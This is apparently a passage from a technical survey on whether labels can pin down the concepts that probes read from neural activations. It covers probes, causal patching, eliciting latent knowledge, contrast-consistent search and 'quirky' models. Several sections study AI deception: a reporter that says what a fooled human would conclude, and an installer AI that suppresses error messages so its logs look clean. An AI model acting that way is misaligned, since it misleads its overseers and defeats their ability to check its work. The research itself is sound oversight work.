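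However, the theorem compares the two networks only with each other, not with the concepts behind the data, so both could represent size in a curved way that no linear probe can recover. It also applies only to the last activations before the output, whereas many probes are fitted to middle layers. Finally, real networks never match exactly, although Roeder and colleagues found evidence that networks' representations get closer to being linear maps of each other as data, network size and training time increase.

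Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, relate the activations to concepts. They assume that discrete latent concepts c generate both the text so far and the next token, and derive

f(x) ≈ A [log p(c = cᵢ | x)]ᵢ + b

The bracket lists the log-probability of every combination of concept values, given the text. Suppose the only concept is whether the text is French, and the probability that it is French is 90%. The two entries then differ by 2.2, the log-odds that the text is French. If A preserves that difference, a linear probe can recover it.

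The formula is exact if the text and the next token together determine the concepts. Otherwise it needs further conditions, including that the tokens used in the proof differ only slightly in what they imply about the concepts. Liu and colleagues find this plausible because a token typically depends on few concepts. The size of A limits probes more seriously, because A has one column for each combination of concept values. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have more than a million combinations, so a network with 4,096 activations can't preserve all the log-probabilities. A probe can read a concept only if A preserves it. Experiments on simulated data and on the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek models were consistent with the theory.

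### Concepts as subspaces

Someone who cares about five concepts may not need to recover everything else that generated the data. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) treats a simple concept as a direction a in the space of latent variables. The points z where the concept has the value b form a flat slice of that space, a · z = b. For example, all figures of size 2 lie in one slice, and all figures of size 3 lie in a parallel one. Figures that are small and dark red lie where a size slice and a colour slice intersect.

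The human input consists of filtered datasets. Someone starts with a base collection and keeps the pictures that appear to have a certain value, such as a size of about 2. If the person's judgement has a normally distributed error with variance σ², the log-density of the filtered pictures differs from that of the base collection by

−(a · z − b)² / (2σ²) + constant

An example with σ = 1 has three filters, for size near 2, colour near 1, and both size and colour near −1. The first filter shows only how far a size is from 2, so sizes of 1.2 and 2.8 both give −0.32. But adding the first two differences and subtracting the third cancels the squares and leaves 3 × size + 2 × colour, plus a constant. At colour 0.5, and leaving out the constant, the result is 4.6 for size 1.2 and 9.4 for size 2.8, so the third filter makes it possible to tell the two sizes apart.

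In general, n + 1 suitably varied filtered datasets and the base collection are enough to recover n concepts up to order, scale and shift. For any two concepts, one filter must use the first but not the second, and another must use the second but not the first. In Rajendran and colleagues' example of five concepts in a latent space of 1,000 dimensions, their method needs seven datasets, while methods that recover the whole space need about 1,000. A proof in the style of the iVAE theorem would need eleven. The concepts don't have to be independent, and the base collection can have almost any distribution.

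In simulations with two to four concepts, the recovered values had average correlations of 0.86 to 0.98 with the true ones. But the theorem compares whole distributions, so each of the seven filtered datasets has to be large, and together they require far more than seven labels. A filter that keeps everything above a threshold, as a yes-or-no label would, also doesn't have the form the theorem assumes.

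Other methods look for concepts in activations without human input. Sparse autoencoders, for example, describe each activation vector as a combination of a few learned directions. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, give a general way to work out what ambiguity such methods leave. A transformation of the concepts remains possible if it is compatible with the assumptions about both the concepts' distribution and how concepts produce activations. If activations are assumed to be a linear function of the concepts, any invertible linear map is compatible with that assumption. Also assuming that the concepts are independent leaves fewer possible maps, as in linear ICA.

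Squires and Ravikumar point out that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data with different random seeds can find very different concepts. Labels would reduce this ambiguity by adding a third requirement to their framework, but they leave this kind of weak supervision to future work.

### More directions than labels

A linear probe computes a score w · h + b from an activation vector h. Suppose h has 4,096 entries and people have labelled 100 examples. Let v be any vector perpendicular to all 100 labelled activation vectors, so that v · hᵢ = 0 for each of them. Then

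(w + v) · hᵢ + b = w · hᵢ + b

and adding v to the probe changes no score on the labelled examples. The 100 equations for v have 4,096 unknowns, so there are at least 3,996 independent directions to choose from. On a new example v · h is usually not zero, so two probes with identical scores on every labelled example can disagree about the next one.

Training procedures usually choose among these probes by regularisation, which penalises large weights. If the penalty is the squared length of w, the best probe gives no weight to any direction perpendicular to all the labelled activations, because such weight would add to the penalty without improving the fit. This is a reasonable default, but it is not evidence about what the labeler meant. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) lists regularisation, the optimiser, when training stops and how the data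 are split as choices that affect a probe's results.

The result of fitting a probe can depend on the scale on which a network represents each concept. Suppose people label a large red figure "large" and a small blue one "small", and the network represents them as (1, 3) and (−1, −3), with size first and colour second. The shortest weight vector that gives scores of 1 and −1 is (0.1, 0.3), so colour contributes 0.9 of the first score and size 0.1. A large blue figure, (1, −3), gets a score of −0.8, so the probe classifies it as small. If the network had used the larger scale for size, the same two labels would have produced a probe that classifies this figure correctly.

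The two networks differ only by an invertible linear map, so they could make identical predictions in pretraining. A probe can compensate for this map if the labels determine its weights. But with few labels, the penalty determines some of the weights, and the length of w differs between the networks.

### Concepts that agree among the labelled examples

The last example had only two labels, but a hundred would have been no better if every large figure had been red and every small one blue. Suppose now that the network represents size and colour on the same scale, with 1 for large or red and −1 for small or blue. The labels are 1 for large and −1 for small. A probe fitted by least squares with a penalty of 10 times the squared length of w gets these weights:

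| Examples where size and colour disagree, out of 100 | Weight on size | Weight on colour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| 50 | 0.91 | 0.00 |

With no disagreeing examples, the probe divides its weight equally between size and colour and gives large blue figures a score of zero. One disagreeing example raises this score to 0.17, which is enough to classify them correctly. But the probe still mixes size and colour, so a figure with size 1 and an unusually strong blue of −2 would score −0.23 and be classified as small. With ten disagreeing examples, the same figure would score 0.53 and be classified as large.

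A few examples whose labels don't match their colour can rule out colour as the meaning of the labels, but removing colour from the probe takes more examples, or more varied ones. If 1% of all figures have this mismatch, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none, and people would have to label about 300 to have a 95% chance of getting at least one. Deliberately looking for such figures takes far less labelling.

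Occasional labelling errors matter less. If each label has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the label on one example in which size and colour disagree favours the concept it matches by odds of 9 to 1, and three such labels that match the same concept favour it by 729 to 1. But these examples only separate size from colour. If large figures are also usually circles, people also need examples in which size and shape disagree.

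### Probes that follow surface cues

In text, the rival concept is often a feature of the wording. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) tested probes for whether answering a user's request requires outside information, whether it requires calculation or other processing, and whether it would change something in the outside world. They trained the probes on 1,600 labelled requests, using activations recorded from four language models before the models began to answer. They then wrote 220 more requests with misleading wording. One mentions a report titled "Current Stock" and asks how many cables it lists. The title suggests that the model must look up live inventory, but the request itself contains the number.

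The table gives the percentage of requests for which a method got all three properties right. The probe results are for Llama 3.1 8B, and the other methods see only the text:

| Method | Ordinary requests | Misleading requests |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on activations | 94.0 | 60.5 |
| Word and word-pair counts | 83.3 | 38.6 |
| Words and short character sequences | 86.0 | 35.9 |
| Sentence embeddings | 84.1 | 37.3 |

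Random guessing would get 12.5% right. On ordinary requests, word counts came within 11 points of the probe, so most of its accuracy there could be achieved from vocabulary alone. The probe's accuracy fell by 34 points on misleading requests, which suggests that it relied partly on cues in the wording. But the text-only methods fell by 45 to 50 points, and the probe's lead over the best of them grew from 8 points to 22. The probes for the other three models showed the same pattern. The probes therefore seem to respond to both the intended properties and the cues that usually accompany them.

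The results also depended on the property. When misleading requests targeted one property at a time, the probe was right about changes to the outside world in 97% of cases, about outside information in 73% and about processing in 67%. The first property may be easier because wording is part of the concept Choo and colleagues intend. They classify a request by its explicit verb, so "find a hotel" doesn't count as a change even if the user intends to book one.

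When asked to classify the ordinary requests in words, Llama got all three properties right only 68% of the time. This lower score may not mean that the model represents more than it expresses, because the probe had learned the labelling rules from 1,600 examples, whereas the model received a description of them and four examples. Choo and colleagues acknowledge this difference and didn't test whether the models use the probed information.

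A cue can also be as simple as position. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, looked for the step at which a model's attempt at a hard mathematics problem becomes unrecoverable. To label this step, they restarted the model several times from different points in its solution and found the point from which it almost never reached the right answer. They compared the probes with a rule that ignores the activations and always picks the step at a fixed fraction of the solution's length. This rule is a strong baseline because the failing step tends to come late, typically about 70% of the way through for the smaller of their two models.

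For that model, a probe trained to find the failing step didn't beat the length rule in any of ten runs. The activations may still contain the information needed to find that step. The labels were noisy because they came from only 4 to 16 restarts per point, and in about half the solutions the activations recorded for the final step came from an earlier step. Averaging five probes did beat the length rule under one of two training settings.

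Another probe had the easier task of predicting whether the final answer was right. It scored a correct solution higher than an incorrect one in 81% of random pairs, compared with 77% or 78% for a classifier that used eleven features of the text. The difference was statistically clear but smaller than the five percentage points Subhnil and colleagues had required in advance.

They also found that two probes on the same activations can rank failures in opposite ways. One was trained to predict final answers and the other to predict the success rates of restarts. For the larger model, they compared solutions that had become unrecoverable partway through with incorrect ones that another attempt could still have fixed. The first probe gave higher confidence to the unrecoverable solution in 76% of random pairs, and the second did so in 40%. The probes also differed in design, so the labels may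 not be the only cause. But the activations evidently don't contain a single "confidence" that any reasonable probe would find.

### Control tasks and baselines

A probe may also succeed because the activations are rich enough to support almost any concept. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, show this with an untrained network with random weights. In a simulation with two latent variables, a linear probe recovered both almost perfectly once the network was about 100 units wide.

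They therefore also measure the reverse, which is how much of the variation in the activations is a linear function of the latent variables. With 1,024 units, this share was about 20% for the random network and 99% for one trained with a strong penalty on its weights. Without the penalty, the trained network reached only 78%, although the probe was just as accurate. In the random network, most of the variation lies in directions that the probe ignores. Pretrained vision networks fell between the random and trained extremes. Kutluozen and colleagues stress that a low score rules out a representation dominated by linear versions of the chosen variables, but a high score doesn't prove that a network has one.

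Control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019, test whether the probe itself did the learning. In a typical control task, every word gets a fixed but random label. If a probe predicts the random labels about as well as the real ones, its accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence about the network. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adds that the evidence a given accuracy provides also depends on how complex the probe is. A linear probe can also fail to find a structure that a nonlinear one recovers.

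But a control task can't distinguish size from colour. Both are real properties of the figures, so a probe for either would do much better than a probe for random labels. A more informative baseline is another meaning that could have produced similar data. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, built one for a language model trained on programs that move a robot around a grid. The training data included each program and the robot's first and last positions, but not the positions in between, which are latent variables.

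They first note that very different rules can explain the same example. For instance, the command to place a marker could send the robot to a random square, if the next command returned it to its original square and placed the marker there. Only the intermediate positions, which are not observed, would differ. They call a latent value "free" if rules that fit all the training data differ on it, and "bound" if the data determine it. Here, the positions after six to ten commands were bound, because the training data included such positions at the end of other programs.

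For the baseline, they exchanged the meanings of "turn right", "turn left" and "move", worked out where the robot would have gone, and trained a second probe on those positions. The amount by which the true meanings beat the exchanged ones is the part of the accuracy that they attribute to what the model learned. With a small nonlinear probe, the results were:

| Values | Accuracy with true meanings | Advantage over exchanged meanings |
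|---|---|---|
| Bound | 48% | 12 points |
| Free | 52% | 4 points |

The probe was more accurate on the free values, but the evidence that the model had learned the true meanings was three times as strong for the bound ones. The evidence favoured the true meanings in both cases, so the model had learned something about values that its training data did not specify. The method works only if researchers can say what the text would have looked like under the other meaning. Jin and Rinard give parts of speech as an example where this is difficult, because it is unclear what English would be like if "dog" were an adverb.

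### Causal interventions

Even if the activations carry a concept, the network may not use it. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) tested for presence and use separately in models that look for hazards in photographs of construction sites. It trained probes for the presence of a worker, the presence of an excavator and the spatial relation between them. For the relation, it kept both images of each matched pair together in either the training or the test data, so the probe could not succeed by recognising a scene. The study still took high accuracy to mean only that the information was available, and used interventions to test whether the model relied on it.

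In activation patching, researchers copy part of the activations from one input into the network's run on another and see whether the answer changes. Tang, Jiang and colleagues applied this in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) to prompts that show Llama-3-8B a few examples of a relation, such as country and capital, and ask it to continue the pattern. They corrupted the examples so that accuracy fell, then patched in activations from the intact prompt. Patching a subspace of 68 to 73 dimensions out of 4,096 restored 78.8% of the lost accuracy, while patching all the other dimensions restored none. Patching random subspaces of the same size had little effect. Patching from a prompt with a different relation moved the answers towards that relation.

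This is much stronger evidence that the model uses the information than a probe's accuracy is. But the theory behind the experiment identifies such a subspace only up to rotation, so its individual axes may not correspond to concepts. Tang and colleagues also warn that patching a subspace can steer a model even if the model doesn't normally use that subspace for the task.

The method of fitting also matters when the intervention adds a direction to the activations. Rajendran and colleagues compared several directions for making a LLaMA model more truthful. The unmodified model got 25.7% of multiple-choice questions right. Adding a probe's weight direction raised this to 27.0%. Adding the average difference between the activations for true and false answers raised it to 28.8%, but also changed the model's other predictions more. They explain the larger gain by arguing that averaging over varied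 pairs of answers should cancel out differences unrelated to truth. But if true answers also tend to be longer, for example, the difference in length won't cancel out, and the direction will reflect both truth and length.

An intervention alone can't show that a component has the intended meaning. Suppose a network learned to classify figures as large or small from data in which nearly all large figures were red, and it uses colour to decide. Copying the colour component from its run on a large red figure into its run on a small blue one changes the answer from "small" to "large". Someone who looked only at such pairs would conclude that the component represents size. Copying the component from a small red figure also changes the answer to "large", which reveals the mistake, but only to someone who can tell that the red figure is small.

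## What if people can label only the cases they can check?

In the examples so far, someone has always been able to label the cases on which two concepts disagree. A labeler who wants to separate size from colour can look for large blue figures. But one possible rival to a concept is "whatever a careful person would conclude", which differs from the intended concept only where careful people are wrong. Asking additional careful people doesn't produce correct labels for those cases.

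### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an automated vault that protects a diamond. A neural network, the predictor, receives the camera footage so far and a plan for operating the vault's machinery, and predicts what the camera will show next. Another part of the system searches for plans whose predicted footage looks good to people. Many plans are too complicated for anyone to understand. Some could produce good footage by letting a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera.

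The predictor may have to keep track of the theft to predict the footage correctly, for example if the picture later tears. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a network to report such facts. The obvious method is to add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal variables and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" A probe is a very simple reporter. People train the reporter on situations they fully understand and hope it also answers correctly in others.

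Christiano and colleagues compare two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator answers according to what the predictor represents as true. If the predictor represents what is at each position in the room, the direct translator checks whether the diamond is at any position inside the vault. A human simulator answers as a human judge would, even where the judge would be wrong. It uses only the plan and the footage to predict what a person who saw them would conclude.

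| Situation | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | yes | yes | yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | no | no | no |
| A thief leaves an obvious fake | no | no | no |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | no | yes | none |

A direct translator can still be wrong if the predictor is wrong. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give the example of a football referee whose linesmen are right 99% of the time. When a linesman makes a mistake, an honest referee repeats it. They also prove, under some technical conditions, that a sufficiently capable AI's honest answers are the true answers when its observations settle the question. For simplicity, the rest of this section treats the direct translator's answers as true.

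### The labelled-support condition

Let T(x) be the truth in situation x, and H(x) the conclusion a person would reach. The labelled support S is the set of situations people can label. If T(x) = H(x) everywhere in S, every label fits both concepts equally well, so more labels from S cannot distinguish them. The coin toss in the first section had the same problem, because no number of tosses could reveal μ separately from σ.

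The general condition also depends on the class of concepts that the reporter is able to represent. Correct labels determine T only if, for every concept c in that class,

c(x) = T(x) for every x in S ⟹ c = T

So the labels fix the intended concept only if no other permitted concept matches it in every labelled situation. There are 16 ways to answer yes or no in the table's four situations. Labels for the first three rows leave two of these, the direct translator's and the human simulator's. If every concept is permitted, each additional kind of situation without a label doubles the number of concepts left, so ten unlabelled kinds leave 1,024. The earlier count of reasoning shortcuts applied the same condition to concepts connected by a known rule.

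With a narrower class of possible concepts, the labelled cases don't have to include the hard ones. Suppose a concept is a number that depends on one activation a, and people can judge it only when a is between 1 and 2, where it equals 2a. If the class contains only straight lines, these labels determine the concept everywhere, including at a = 50, where its value is 100. If the class also contains lines that bend, a line that follows 2a up to a = 3 and then rises half as fast also fits every label, but its value at a = 50 is 53. The labels can't show which class is right, because the two concepts agree wherever anyone can check.

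Friedl and colleagues prove a related result for AI systems that learn from feedback. In their model, an evaluator rewards answers that match the evaluator's own best guess. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Then, throughout training, the system gets the same rewards as it would if true answers were rewarded. A system that always gives the evaluator's answer is therefore optimal in training, and a training method with no preference among optimal systems may produce it.

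One of their examples is an AI trained on an engineer's labels to recognise correct computer code. Even if every label is right, the AI may learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say. These predictions differ when the code has bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The paper's title is stronger than its theorem, which shows that dishonest systems are possible but not how likely they are. The theorem also doesn't cover training methods that examine a system's internal workings or that favour honest solutions for some other reason. However, Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so the ambiguity remains even when the AI's concepts need no translation.

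### Confident mistakes

The tie between T and H requires perfect labels. Suppose instead that people label 1,000 situations and are confidently wrong about 10 of them, all convincing fakes. Suppose also that the training objective assumes 2% random label noise, so a label has probability 0.98 if it agrees with the reporter and 0.02 if it doesn't. The human simulator agrees with all 1,000 labels and the direct translator with 990, so their log-likelihoods are

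human simulator: 1,000 ln 0.98 = −20.2

direct translator: 990 ln 0.98 + 10 ln 0.02 = −59.1

The difference is 10 ln 49, or about 39 natural-log units, which corresponds to odds of 8 × 10¹⁶ to 1 in favour of the human simulator. More labels of the same kind make the problem worse, because the difference grows to 389 units with 10,000 labels and 100 confident mistakes.

Assuming a different noise rate changes the size of the gap but not its direction. The gap is 22 units at 10% assumed noise and disappears only at 50%. If the noise rate is estimated from the labels, the gap grows to 56 units, because the human simulator can then explain every label without noise.

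Random errors don't have this effect. If the ten wrong labels came from people pressing the wrong button by accident, the human simulator would also fail to predict them, because it predicts only what a person would conclude. Both reporters would then have a log-likelihood of −59.1. Accidental errors also average out if several people label each situation, but people who see the same convincing fake will probably all make the same mistake.

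Friedl and colleagues make this distinction precise. A mistake is learnable if, from what the AI can observe, the evaluator's most probable answer differs from the most probable truth. When the AI can determine the truth and the answer is yes or no, this means that people get some recognisable kind of case wrong more than half the time. Ten mistakes about the same kind of fake meet this condition, but ten slips spread over 1,000 labels don't. Every system that is optimal in training gives the evaluator's answer wherever there is a learnable mistake, even though it represents the truth. A real network may not be exactly optimal, so this guarantee may not apply to it.

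Labelers can avoid confident mistakes by skipping every situation they have doubts about. This shrinks the set of labelled situations, and at best it reduces the human simulator's advantage to a tie.

Christiano and colleagues still don't regard labelling errors as the main obstacle. If training favored the direct translator, a few errors wouldn't overturn that preference. In the example, a preference of 39 units would offset ten mistakes. People would reach that limit after 1,000 labels at a mistake rate of 1%, and after 100,000 at 0.01%. Their rule of thumb is that if 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter, any error rate well below 1 in 10,000 is tolerable. They also expect that people could find and recheck a handful of labels that had a large influence on the reporter. They are more concerned that training may have no such preference, in which case even perfect labels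 are not enough.

### Accounting for what people believe

Mistaken labels can still be informative to someone who knows how people form their judgements. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies an AI that installs software while a person sees only a log of its work. The person compares pairs of logs and tends to choose the one that seems to reflect a better outcome. Standard training treats these choices as judgements of what happened, so it learns how good each outcome looks to the person. If people don't suspect that a clean log may hide a failure, the AI learns to suppress error messages.

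Lang and colleagues then ask what the comparisons would determine if the person's beliefs were known exactly. Let G be the list of true values of all possible sequences of events, and B the matrix of probabilities that the person assigns to those sequences after seeing each log. The person's choices depend only on BG, the expected value of each log. With unlimited comparisons, another list of values fits them equally well if and only if it has the form

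G + G′ + constant, where BG′ = 0

and G′ is itself a sum of rewards for individual steps.

For example, a successful installation might produce the same log whether or not the AI suppressed error messages. If the person thinks the two cases are equally likely, the comparisons determine only the average of their values. That average is 3 if the installation is worth 5 without suppression and 1 with it, but it is also 3 if those values are −94 and 100. An AI that learned the second pair would try to suppress error messages, even though the training method had a perfect description of the person's beliefs.

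In another of their examples, no such rival exists, because none of the candidates for G′ is a sum of rewards for individual steps. The restriction on the permitted class rules out the rivals, as the restriction to straight lines did earlier. In four small simulations, standard training never found the best behaviour, while training that accounted for the person's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of these three successes to luck, because their theory left an ambiguity in that case.

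People don't have beliefs about every possible sequence of events, however. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) instead assume that people think in terms of a few features and that the value of an outcome is a weighted sum of them. In the vault, the features might be "the diamond is safe", with a weight of 10, and "the vault is damaged", with a weight of −4. Someone who believes only the first is true of a scene rates it 10, and someone who believes both are true rates it 6. These two ratings determine both weights, so a theft that damages the vault must be worth −4, even if nobody has ever rated a scene they believed showed such a theft.

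The beliefs don't have to be true. Even if the scene rated 10 showed a perfect fake, the rating still reveals how much the person values a safe diamond. But the combinations of features people believe they have seen must linearly span all the combinations that can occur. This requirement is a labelled-support condition in which the support consists of beliefs. If every scene seems to show either both features or neither, the ratings determine only that the weights add up to 6, so weights of 3 and 3 fit as well as 10 and −4.

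This approach needs an accurate account of what people believe, although Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in it do little harm when the ambiguity is zero. Valuing a new scene correctly also requires knowing its true features, which is harder. The ratings show how much people care about the diamond in the vault, but someone still has to find out whether it is there.

### Concepts without any labels

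For some concepts, people can't label any cases, so there are no easy examples from which a reporter might generalise. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a drone that sends its operator raw measurements from a laser scanner. The operator sees the same numbers as the drone's AI but can't work out the shapes of objects from them. Labels for other concepts help only if a known rule or some other assumption connects those concepts to the unlabelled one.

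People also label some of their concepts more than others. *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, by Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, argues that supervised methods are biased towards simple concepts people know how to annotate, such as tense, pronouns or the language of a text. Its method instead groups a language model's inputs by how the model responds, then looks for the concepts that separate the groups. For instance, a model might judge from short biographies whether people earn six-figure salaries, and its answers might depend on occupation and, for middling incomes, also on gender.

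They assume that, for each concept, changing it alone can turn one kind of response into another. With one further assumption, they recover the concepts up to order and scale. In simulations with two concepts, the learned variables had correlations of 0.91 to 0.99 with the true ones, compared with 0.60 to 0.81 for methods without the assumption. But nobody can verify the assumption for a real model, and people still have to recognise and name what the method finds. The method also misses any concept that doesn't affect the chosen responses.

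Christiano and colleagues limit their "narrow" version of the problem to questions that people already understand and that have unambiguous answers. Suppose someone asks Bob to pick a number between 1 and 10, and tiny machines in his brain make him say 7. An AI could call the choice random, because people have no better account of such choices. But if the machines made him say that Paris is the capital of France, the AI would be wrong to explain his answer by saying he learned it at school.

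They think narrow answers may be enough for safety. An AI that reliably reports whether people are alive, healthy and free from interference would give those people time to learn about everything else. But they acknowledge that it wouldn't detect subtle manipulation, such as an advertisement that slowly changes a person's values by means nobody understands. They hope to deal with that another way.

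### Many interpretations fit the labels

Another objection comes from model theory, the branch of logic that studies when sentences are true under an interpretation. An interpretation assigns an object or a property to each word. Labels amount to sentences such as "the diamond is in the vault in situation 12", and a reporter interprets them by connecting "diamond" and "vault" to parts of the network. Training requires only that the labels be true under the reporter's interpretation. The intended interpretation connects "diamond" to the network's representation of diamonds, but other interpretations may make the same sentences true.

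Some of these interpretations fit by accident, and more labels remove them. Suppose a network has 4,096 independent yes-or-no variables that have nothing to do with the diamond, each true half the time. After three labels, about 512 of them match all three by chance. After ten labels about four do, and after 30 almost certainly none do. If a reporter can combine variables, there are many more accidental matches, but a preference for simple combinations reduces their number.

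Other interpretations would fit the labels no matter how many there were. Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem implies that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, a standard formal language, is true under some interpretation. A reporter could therefore predict what a person would say about the vault and then choose meanings for the words that make this answer true of the network. Its answers would always be true under those meanings, but it would report a stolen diamond as safe whenever a person would. A guarantee that the reporter translates honestly is not enough unless it also specifies which interpretation to use.

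One response is to require that an interpretation reflect how the network uses its variables. Christiano and colleagues include such a requirement in their informal criteria for knowledge. Some feature of the network's computation must reliably track the fact, and this must improve the network's predictions. The requirement excludes a dictionary that changes to suit each answer and variables that match the labels by coincidence. It doesn't exclude the human simulator, since the predictor does compute how the vault will look on camera. The objection therefore adds rival interpretations besides the human simulator but doesn't depend on it, and a response to one may not address the other.

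### Reasons to expect a direct translator

A network that predicts the consequences of a theft must represent the theft in some usable form, so a reporter doesn't have to work out from scratch that the theft happened. Language models provide some evidence of this. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites earlier findings that models can often estimate whether their own answers are right, and that researchers can find, without using labels, directions in a model's activations that track truth.

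This reply shows that the intended concept is probably among the candidates, but not that it is the only one. A model that predicts human text also has to represent what people believe, including their mistakes, so its activations may contain both T and H. The reply is also weaker for facts that don't affect anything the network predicts. If a theft left no trace in the footage, training would not directly require the predictor to represent it, although the predictor might still do so through a general method for tracking objects.

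Training might also find the direct translator by default. Christiano and colleagues consider this plausible because the predictor already represents what is happening. A direct translator only has to locate the relevant variables, whereas a human simulator has to reproduce all of a person's reasoning about the scene. If training favours simple solutions, it could therefore produce the direct translator even though the labels don't distinguish between the two.

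But the human simulator can be simpler than the direct translator when the network's concepts are very different from people's. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to simple rules. Suppose the predictor tracks every cell, while people see only rough counts of live cells and think in terms of moving objects. A direct translator must store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its complexity grows in proportion to the size of the patterns. The complexity of people's reasoning about how the objects move grows more slowly, so the human simulator is simpler for large enough patterns. It may be simpler still if the predictor already contains a model of human reasoning that the reporter can reuse.

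A linear probe's default can depend on an incidental property such as scale. A penalty on large weights makes the probe rely mostly on whichever concept the network represents on the larger scale, as in the earlier example with size and colour. If that concept is whether the vault looks safe to people, the probe will classify a perfect fake as the diamond. The same labels would produce a probe that detects the theft if the larger-scale concept were whether the diamond is there.

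## How do probes trained on checkable cases behave on harder ones?

Researchers can simulate missing labels by using questions whose answers they know. They train the probe on labels for the easy questions and keep the answers to the hard ones for testing. They usually measure a probe by its AUROC, the share of random pairs of one true and one false statement in which the probe scores the true one higher. A perfect probe gets 1, guessing gets 0.5, and a probe that ranks every pair in the wrong order gets 0.

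The same design works for fine-tuning, where the labels adjust the model itself. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of the improvement from training on hard questions a model also gets from training on easy ones. Suppose a model gets 50% of hard questions right without training, 70% after training on hard questions and 66% after training on easy ones. The easy labels recovered 16 of the 20 points, or 80%. On four collections of science, general-knowledge, maths and reasoning questions, easy labels usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the improvement. They could even beat hard labels if people could collect more of them for the same money or labelled them more accurately.

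However, performance may start to decline when the gap in difficulty is large enough. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues also remark in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that training on easy data doesn't work that well in practice if the hard data are too different.

### Looking for truth without labels

The opposite approach uses the hard questions themselves, but no labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which answers each question both ways ("Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No") and records a language model's activations for each version. It then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from the first and the average "No" activation from the second, so that the final word no longer separates them. A linear probe turns the results into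 probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that each version is true. Training minimises the average of

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term of the loss is zero when the probe's probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1. The second is small only when one of them is close to zero, which stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the terms are 0.01 and 0.04. The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", but a few anchor labels can.

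Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. When Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

They argued that few of a model's features besides truth would be this consistent. In a separate post, *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* (Burns, 2022), Burns conjectured that a very capable model would represent only a small number of "truth-like" features, such as what is true and what people believe. If researchers could list them all, a few more bits of information would identify the right one.

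Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that consistency doesn't distinguish truth from other properties. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words. A probe that sets p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions with the property, and the reverse for all others, has zero loss. They compare this to the result of Locatello and colleagues that data alone can't identify disentangled variables. The theorem doesn't establish whether a linear probe can represent a given property or whether training would find it, so they also ran experiments.

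In one experiment, researchers added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews. CCS and two other unsupervised methods then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many of the CCS probes identified the added word with 100% accuracy. In another, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a third, the prompt said that Alice gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting points, predicted her wrong answers on that topic. Probes trained on correct labels worked well in all these experiments, so the activations still contained the right answers.

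Farquhar and colleagues also doubt that there are only a few truth-like features, because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict internet text. Ten yes-or-no answers could in principle single out one of 1,000 candidates, so the number of candidates may not be the main problem. It is harder to get answers that separate truth from what people believe.

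A more recent method searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) used it in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* to train an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku without human labels. Another model's reward system scored this assistant higher than one trained with human supervision in 60% of comparisons. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of the same work, reports that the method was also competitive with human labels on common misconceptions and on checking maths solutions.

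### Models that err on cue

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make known mistakes in a known context. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of twelve sets of yes-or-no questions. The training answers were correct when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and followed a systematic error when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he rejects 34 + 25 = 59 and accepts 34 + 25 = 69.

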